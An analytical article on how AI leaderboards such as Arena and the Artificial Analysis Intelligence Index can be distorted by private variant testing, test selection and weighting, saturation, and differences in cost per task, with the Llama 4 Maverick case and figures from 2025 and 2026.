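The best-known case of tuning to Arena is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in early April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena differed from the one they could download, because Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version".

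Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers in them as longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. This version ranked second on the ordinary leaderboard and fifth with style control. Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

Luck probably doesn't explain most of this fall, because the two versions were different models that wrote visibly different answers. Style control moved the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference. The fall of 30 places also exaggerates the gap in quality. The Decoder notes that many models had nearly the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7. The downloadable Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models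 on the ECI at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

Arena said in a statement on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also promised to change its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained its models on test sets and blamed early hosting problems for the models' uneven quality elsewhere.

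Yann LeCun said in an interview as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. When Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled the episode and treated Meta's new benchmark results as provisional until independent experts had tested them.

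### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. The study combines data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

To find the private variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for prompts with images. The true numbers could be higher, because the sample covered only a small share of the battles.

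Singh and colleagues also suspect that private testing explains some rapid changes in first place. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model took the lead a day later. Google could hardly have developed two new models in a week, so it had probably been testing several at once. That is plausible, but a company can also have two versions ready without choosing them by their Arena scores.

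The paper simulates how much a company gains by picking its best variant, but it reports two different results. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary gives about 100 points from 10. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier version of the simulation. The variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce the first gain and about 65 points to produce the second. In a second simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could test several variants and the rival could submit only one.

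The researchers also ran a live experiment in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Each copy of the smaller model had an interval of about ±21 points, so noise alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. A company that published the better of two such scores would still overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger variants is slightly more than noise alone would usually produce. It is also consistent with the 27-point spread that produced the smaller simulated gain, but a single pair is very weak evidence.

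### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, answered the charges in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Subject | Charge | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private tests | An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many variants | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows |
| Gain from picking the best variant | About 50 points from 20 variants, or 100 from 10 | About 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes, falling to zero with fresh votes |
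| Identical copies | They scored 1069 and 1052 | The confidence intervals overlap |
| Share of data | Proprietary models got 61.4% and fully open-source models 8.9% | Open models had 40.9% |
| Share of battles | A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, a Reka model in at most 3.3% | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the user experience |
| Training on Arena data | It more than doubled a model's win rate on the test Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so the result says little about Arena |
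| Removed models | Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models clearly |

The two sides agree that companies could test several variants privately, that the largest companies tested the most, and that Arena published scores only for models that became public. Arena did not contest the count of 27 Meta variants.

Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about whether access to private testing was fair. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models (including image models) for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That is evidence against simple favouritism towards the largest companies, although Cohere had submitted some of these models for Singh and colleagues' study. The researchers argue that only some developers knew they could test many variants at once.

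The dispute over data shares is mostly about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models whose parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

The most important disagreement for the rankings is over the size of the gain from private testing. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck. Arena considers only the luck a problem, because it sees helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. When it repeated the calculation for identical models with real Arena data, it found a much smaller effect.

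Later work supports Arena's estimate of the gain from luck. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena battles to estimate how much a company would gain from noise by publishing the best of 27 variants. The gain was 45 points with about 163 battles per model. It fell to a projected 10 points with 3,464 votes, the median number a model has when it joins the leaderboard.

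Ten points is far less than 50 or 100, but it can still decide which model ranks first. It is more than Claude Fable 5's lead in the summer of 2026 or Gemini 4 Carbon's in late November. New votes will eventually remove such an advantage, but a model gets the most attention at launch, when its score may still be based on the private votes.

Arena also argues that tuning a model to people's preferences is good, The Decoder reported. This is true if voters prefer the more useful answer and the public gets the model they voted for. Neither condition clearly held for Maverick, because voters had rewarded long, heavily formatted answers and Meta released a different model from the one they had voted on.

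### Training on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that serves its own model to Arena can see every prompt that model receives, and it can collect more prompts by testing more variants. Under Arena's policy in 2025, developers whose models ran on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data is by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their share of Arena data. They compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o judged the answers, and also tested them on MMLU.

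| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on Arena-like prompts but not at all on general knowledge. This is good evidence that developers can tune a model to the kinds of requests people make on Arena, but it doesn't show how many points they would gain on the leaderboard. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, are closely correlated with Arena scores across models in general. But a model trained specifically for such prompts could still gain much more on Arena-Hard than it would with Arena's human voters.

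Arena's supply of new prompts only partly protects against such tuning. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-copies. A company can also use a large sample of last month's prompts to predict what kinds will come next and decide which skills to train, even if it never trains on the prompts themselves.

### Models that Arena stops showing

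By the study's count, Arena had retired or almost stopped showing 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Open models were therefore somewhat more likely to be left with old scores.

An old score can become misleading if the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the first task more common early on and the second more common later. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. D's rating recovered when it stayed on the leaderboard throughout. When it left halfway, its rating still mainly reflected the task it was worse at, and the four models ranked in a different order.

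The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena reweights battles, but this can't show how a retired model would do on prompts it never received. Old scores affect the middle and bottom of the table more than first place, because Arena rarely has a reason to retire a leading model.

### Arena's present rules

Arena first planned to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, a threshold it included in its leaderboard policy. A company with 10 variants would have avoided the mark, even though most of the score gain from luck comes from the first 10.

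On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced the current "preliminary" label, which applies to every model it tested anonymously before release, no matter how many variants the developer tried. The policy no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs to lose the label. It also doesn't specify whether the private votes still count toward the score. If they do, luck still affects the score, though the effect becomes small for a model with tens of thousands of votes.

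Under the current policy, developers can still test several variants and get the results privately from Arena. They can withdraw a variant before its test is complete, but if a model is already public, they can't stop its test, and Arena publishes the score whatever the result.

Arena's rules now make a repeat of the Maverick case harder. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

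Arena has not adopted the study's two strongest recommendations. One was to publish every score, including those of variants a developer withdraws. The other was to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with developers. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

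Some smaller rules changed during 2026. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let developers choose the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) used to test a public model. It also mentioned extra battles for new and leading models. Arena later removed both passages, but to improve the user experience it can still adjust how often models appear.

### Evidence from 2026

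Luck is probably less of a problem than it was. Early scores are marked preliminary, and Messing's estimate suggests that a typical new model has enough votes to keep the gain from luck to about 10 points. It is harder to say whether companies test fewer variants or tune their models less, because the number of private variants is still not public.

Gaps between a model's leaderboard rankings are only weak evidence of tuning. Meta's Muse Wonder, for example, ranked higher on Arena than on the Intelligence Index in early November 2026. Tuning a model to Arena's voters would produce such a gap, but so would simply making a model that is pleasant to talk to.

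Companies can also pick the best of several variants on fixed tests, which they can often run privately. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. They assume that none of the variants is truly better than the rival model, then find the largest number of variants for which the best one would win by the published margin at most 5% of the time.

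They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be clear even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. Under the strictest version of the calculation, that lead would still be clear with eight hidden variants if the correlation between their scores was at least 0.56, but not with 27. On a crowded leaderboard, ordinary sampling error is therefore enough to make most gaps unclear, and hidden selection matters mainly for the few leads that are large enough to be clear without it.

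Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so their scores are correlated. In the cases Yang and Chen examined, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The correlation reduces the correction less on Arena, where each variant gets its own votes on different prompts.

Outsiders can't easily estimate the correlation. In one family of five Qwen variants, it was 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the combined score. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the random variation in that score. When the researchers treated whole subjects as the random sample instead of single questions, the correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92.

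Picking the best of several variants can raise a model's score more when the judge is a language model. In Messing's projection for 3,464 battles per model, the best of 27 variants gains 41 points with a single judge and prompt, compared with 10 points with human voters. More battles reduce the noise from the choice of battles, but not the error from the choice of judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts lowers the gain to 7 points.

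Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to disclose how many variants they tested and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. The number alone is not enough, because a developer can use the first results to design the next variants. Leaderboards could also retest the chosen variant on new data, which removes the benefit of picking a variant with a lucky score, even if the developer never discloses how many it tried. A held-out test, whose questions or answers developers can't see, also makes it harder to tune a model to the leaderboard.

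## How the choice and revision of tests reorder models

Anyone who averages several tests into one score has to decide which tests to include and how much each should count. These choices can decide first place even when every test result is exact. Suppose two models take four tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Equal weights | Weights of 20, 30, 30 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
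| A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 50 | 52 | 50 | 46 | 49.5 | 49.8 |

Model A leads when all four tests count equally, and model B leads when the middle two count for more. The gap between their averages is the sum of their gaps on each test, each multiplied by that test's weight. A is 10 points ahead on test 1 and 10 behind on test 3, so moving one percentage point of weight from test 1 to test 3 cuts A's lead by 0.2 points. Moving 2.5 percentage points would erase its half-point lead. The right weights depend on what the reader wants a model to do.

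Scores at the top of the Intelligence Index are often close enough for the choice of tests to matter. When version 5.0 came out on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 5.5 was 4 points ahead on HLE-Diamond and Astra was 4 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. If Artificial Analysis had dropped HLE-Diamond and given its 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5's lead would have shrunk by 0.8 points, which is most of the published lead.

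Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5.0. Opus 5.5 led three and Astra led two, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder Full led one each. Any of the six could have ranked first overall if a single test had carried all the weight.

A test's influence also depends on how far apart the models score on it. If a test counts for 20% but every leading model scores between 90 and 92, it can change the gap between two of them by at most 0.4 points. HLE-Diamond counts for only 10%, but Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, which alone put them 3.1 points apart on the Index.

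A skill can count for more than the weight of its category. The coding category makes up 25% of version 5, but Terminal-Bench-Science, which is in the science category, also requires a model to write and run commands. That test and the two coding tests together make up 40% of the total.

### The Intelligence Index in 2026

Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the Index between January and November 2026, four of which began in September. Version 4.0 weighted four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. The table gives each test's percentage weight in the four larger updates that followed.

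| Test | What it covers | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a text terminal | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
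| SciCode | Code for scientific problems | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, later HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
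| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with a penalty for wrong guesses | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Share with held-out questions or answers | | about 20 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Versions 4.1, 4.1.1, 5.0 and 5.0.1 left the leader in place:

| Version | Date (2026) | Top of the table before | Top of the table after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Top score 73 | GPT-5.2 50, Claude Opus 4.5 49, Gemini 3 Pro 48 |
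| 4.1 | 16 June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 60, Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | Claude Opus 5 61, Fable 5 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 | Opus 5 63 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Opus 5 (in August) | Claude Fable 5.1, then GPT-6 Astra |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Fable 5.1, then Astra | Fable 5.1 and Astra 53, Opus 5 51 |
| 5.0 | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 56 | Opus 5.5 58, Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 |
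| 5.0.1 | November | Gemini 4 Carbon 59, Opus 5.5 58 | Carbon 60, Opus 5.5 59 |

Version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies had long quoted in their marketing, as VentureBeat noted: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). The best models already scored about 90% on MMLU-Pro and 97% on AIME 2025, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from deeplearning.ai. GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt replaced the three tests.

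The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although no model had become worse. Replacing a few tests can lower a score by about this much. If a model scores 90 on three of ten equally weighted tests, and those three are replaced by tests on which it scores 20, its average drops by 21 points. The deeplearning.ai article gives GPT-5.2 a new score of 51, while The Decoder gives it 50. This difference is as large as the gap between first and second place in The Decoder's figures.

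In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. It also replaced two tests of agents with harder successors and raised the weight of the agents category from 25% to 34%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, stayed first.

The order changed more further down. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves the scores of 7 June, nine days before the update:

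| Model | v4.0, 7 June | v4.1, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The top two models lost about 5 points each. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11, and its gap behind Opus 4.8 grew from 4 points to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been 3 points behind MiniMax M3, was now level with it. The two lists may not use the same effort setting for every model, but most of these changes probably come from the new tests and weights.

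In version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) kept the same tests but replaced the language models that graded three of them, and corrected the grading of the banking test. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Two weeks earlier, the top three models had been within 2 points of each other (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a new grader could have changed the leader if it had affected a different model.

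Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 of its Index for months and had postponed changes to keep the Index stable during a series of major launches, but by early September it had decided that it could not wait any longer. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, on which Fable 5 had scored 93% in Vals AI's test, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It also doubled the share of held-out tests to 40% to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the Index. The held-out material was AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt.

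Opus 5 led in August, and Fable 5.1 led after the update. But Fable 5.1 and Astra had both been released only days earlier, so the change of leader is not evidence that the new tests changed the order.

Version 4.3 is a better case because the same two models were on top and it came only three days later, according to the change log in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Astra did better than Fable 5.1 on both new tests, and Fable 5.1's lead became a tie at 53. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to Fable 5.1's 52.0%, a difference of 0.7 points on the Index. The earlier lead may have been less than a point, so even this change at the top could have been very small.

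Later in September, two minor updates changed the judges and the rating formula for tests in which language models compare two pieces of work. Opus 5.5 then led version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index with 58 points, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows. Sonnet 5.5 had entered in second place with 56, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

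Version 5.0 was the largest update since January. Five of the nine tests were new or revised, but Opus 5.5 stayed in first place and kept its score of 58. Astra replaced Sonnet 5.5 in second place. Astra and Argon had both scored 53 at the end of September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On version 5.0, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50.

The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5.0. (Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its parameters.) Four of the new or revised tests account for about 11 of the 12 points:

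| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2 | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

The gap may exist because the new tests are harder and Kimi does worse on hard tasks, although it had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Tuning to public questions could explain lower scores on the held-out tests, but more than half of the gap comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are public.

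### When a test stops separating models

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI.

A small gap between scores near the maximum can reflect a substantial difference between models. If one model scores 98% and another 96%, the first gives 49 right answers for each wrong one and the second gives 24, so the first model's odds of being right are about twice as high. In the middle of the scale, doubling the odds would raise a score from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points instead of 2.

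Comparing models by their remaining errors can also exaggerate the difference between them. On a test of 100 questions, "half as many errors" may mean a difference of only two questions. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a score of 97% means about one wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and a model can score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

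A test can stop being useful while the top score is still well below 100%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was only 79.2% in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew support for the test because of faulty marking and because models had been trained on it. If, for example, 15% of the 500 tasks rejected every solution except the original one, a model that had not memorised any solutions could score at most 85%, only about 29 tasks more than the leader. A model that had memorised the original solutions could still pass the faulty tasks, so a higher score might reflect memory more than skill.

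Test makers can also repair a test instead of dropping it. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam from the same makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and this mix acts as another set of weights on the overall score. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and Astra 50%. Opus 5.5's 4-point overall lead comes entirely from the knowledge questions. If those questions made up a quarter of the test instead of half, the lead would be 2 points.

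A third option is to remove the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, and seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. The Index uses only the other 40. Astra scored 72% on these at high effort, and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models would also have solved the 30 easy questions, they would have scored 84% and 78% on the full set, so removing those questions widened the gap from about 6 points to 11. The wider gap gives physics more influence on the Index, although its weight is still 10%. It doesn't make the order of the two models more certain, because the sampling error grows by about the same factor.

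Harder tests also widen the score gap between settings of the same model. The gap between Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5.0, and GPT-6.1 Sol's gap grew from 10 to 20. A model's rank now depends more on its effort setting.

A test hard enough to separate the leading models may hardly separate weaker ones. For example, most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%.

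### Why leaderboards disagree on the same day

Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Intelligence Index when Anthropic released it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In late November, it was still seventh on Arena with 1503 points, 24 behind Carbon, which means users would prefer Carbon only about 53 times in 100. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 has never been first, and newer models have far exceeded it. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or roughly 10 points in nine months.

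Both results can be right, because a large difference in ability can produce a small difference on Arena if few prompts are hard enough to reveal it. Suppose nine in ten Arena prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, so users pick each model half the time. On the remaining prompts, Carbon is clearly better and wins 85% of the votes. Its overall share is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 85%, or 53.5%, almost exactly the share expected from the ratings.

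In the ECI, Epoch AI gives harder benchmarks a larger role, treating their results as more informative about general capability. It doesn't set the weights by hand, but human judgement still affects the ranking because people choose which benchmarks to include.

Alternatively, Opus 4.6 may rank high because people like the way it writes. Arena's style control doesn't adjust for tone or for how well an answer fits what the user wanted. Arena's table for expert prompts would help tell the two explanations apart. If Opus 4.6 were much further behind there than on the main table, easy prompts would be the likelier reason.

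Leaderboards also differ in how they treat wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, a model can decline to answer a question. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly rather than declined. It calls this share the hallucination rate. In late October, it reported a rate of 50% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra, 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

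| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 are calculated from its score and hallucination rate, assuming that the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This formula reproduces the published scores of both Google models to within a point.

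Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but Carbon had the best score because it guessed less. Similarly, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it hallucinated more than other frontier models. A wrong guess does little harm when a person checks every answer, but it may do a lot when an agent works unsupervised, because the agent can build further steps on the mistake.

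The penalty for wrong guesses was large enough to decide first place on the Index. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Index and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. Together they added 10.3 points to Carbon's score and 9.0 to that of Opus 5.5. If accuracy had counted for the whole 15%, Carbon would have received 8.7 points and Opus 5.5 would have received 9.8. Carbon led by only 59 to 58 on 28 October, so this shift of 2.3 points would have kept Opus 5.5 first, even allowing for rounding.

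On Arena, the effect of a wrong guess depends on whether the voter notices it. A voter who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident mistake to "I don't know." This advantage can't be decisive, though, because the two Google models guessed least and still held the top two places on Arena in November.

Two leaderboards from the same publisher can have different leaders on the same day. On 28 October, Carbon was first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index but second on its Coding Agent Index, with 59 points to Opus 5.5's 62. The coding index covers only programming and is based on running models in coding tools, in this case Google's Antigravity CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

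### New tests or comparable scores

A leaderboard that keeps the same tests gradually loses the ability to separate the best models, but if it replaces them often, readers can't compare its scores over time. New tests are also hard to make. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while the field knows much less about how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

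Comparing scores from different versions of the Index can make a better model look worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 points on version 4.0 in early June, 46 on version 4.1, and 30 by the end of September. Argon, Google's next large model, then entered with 53. That was 4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's June score, but 23 points above its score on the same version as Argon.

Re-running old models on each new version of a benchmark separates the effect of the new tests from the effect of new models, because any change in an old model's score must come from the tests, their weighting, the grading or the way the model is run. It also lets readers compare two models released months apart on the same tasks.

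But re-running the tests is expensive, and Artificial Analysis' site lists 673 models. Running Opus 5.5 once on version 4.3.2 cost $8,708, although most models cost much less. Version 4.1.1 changed little, and after its release all the published scores used it. For version 5, Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, according to Globaia, a site that had used the Index for a chart of AI progress since 2023. Globaia switched the chart to the ECI in November because version 5 no longer covered the whole period.

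Some old models are also no longer available, and others may have changed while keeping the same name. Even a complete set of new scores would not be enough to determine how much models have improved, because old models can all score close to zero on tests designed for the newest ones. These scores hide the differences between old models, just as a saturated test hides the differences between strong ones.

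Artificial Analysis makes a smaller compromise of this kind within AA-Briefcase. The test's ratings come from comparisons between models, so adding a new model could change every older model's rating. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the Index when it adds the model. This keeps older scores stable but excludes later comparisons that might have made them more accurate.

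Removing doubtful tests may barely change the order of models but still change the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark scores to measure how fast prices fall for a given quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test material that may have appeared in training data) left the model rankings nearly identical, with an agreement of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But it moved the estimated yearly change in prices by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points (about 52%) a year.

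The high agreement suggests that the broad order of strong and weak models is reliable, but it is little evidence of which model ranks first. In a long table, two leaders less than a point apart can swap places with almost no effect on the overall agreement. The shift in the price estimate also shows that a measure of progress can change even when the ranking stays stable. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate index for comparisons over time, the Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale for models released years apart.

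## What the top-ranked model costs to use

Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in late November 2026 with 65 points and cost an average of $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis ranked it the most expensive of 73 models in its price range. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and cost $6.44 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

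### How a bill adds up

Developers usually charge for a model by the token, with one price for input (the text the model reads) and a higher price for output (the text it writes). Output includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so more reasoning raises the bill even if the answer stays the same length. Running a model three times and keeping the best result costs about three times as much as running it once.

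An agent usually rereads the whole history of its work at every step, and a single task can take 20 to 100 steps, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk. Developers therefore store (cache) text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model rereads it. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI took 90% off the input price for cached text and added 25% for storing new text.

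Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and works for 20 steps. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 1,000. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the bill is:

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, stored for reuse | 58,000 | $5.00 | $0.29 |
| Input read from the cache | 722,000 | $0.40 | $0.29 |
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
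| Total | 800,000 | | $0.98 |

Without caching, the same task would cost $3.52. If the agent needed 40 steps instead of 20, the cached cost would more than double to $2.19, because the model would reread a longer history in the later steps.

Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million when Artificial Analysis ran it on the Index. The output cost $11,000 at $40 per million. The input would have cost $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, but only about $4,500 if all of it had come from the cache at Anthropic's 98% discount. For its published costs, Artificial Analysis uses live measurements of how often each model's input typically comes from the cache. A company whose requests have less text in common will pay more.

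### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it uses more tokens. If one model costs $20 per million output tokens and uses 60,000 of them per task, its output costs $1.20 per task. For a model that costs $50 per million but uses only 20,000, the output costs $1.00.

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Index. Argon's tokens were cheaper, but it generated 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Artificial Analysis reported at Argon's launch that Argon would cost $3.98 per task at Google's standard prices, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A temporary 50% discount reduced Argon's cost to $1.99 per task, making it cheaper than Astra.

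A model can also cost less to use than its token price suggests. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it cost only about 60% more per task on the Index. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, it cost about 15% more per task, because it used a third as many tokens.

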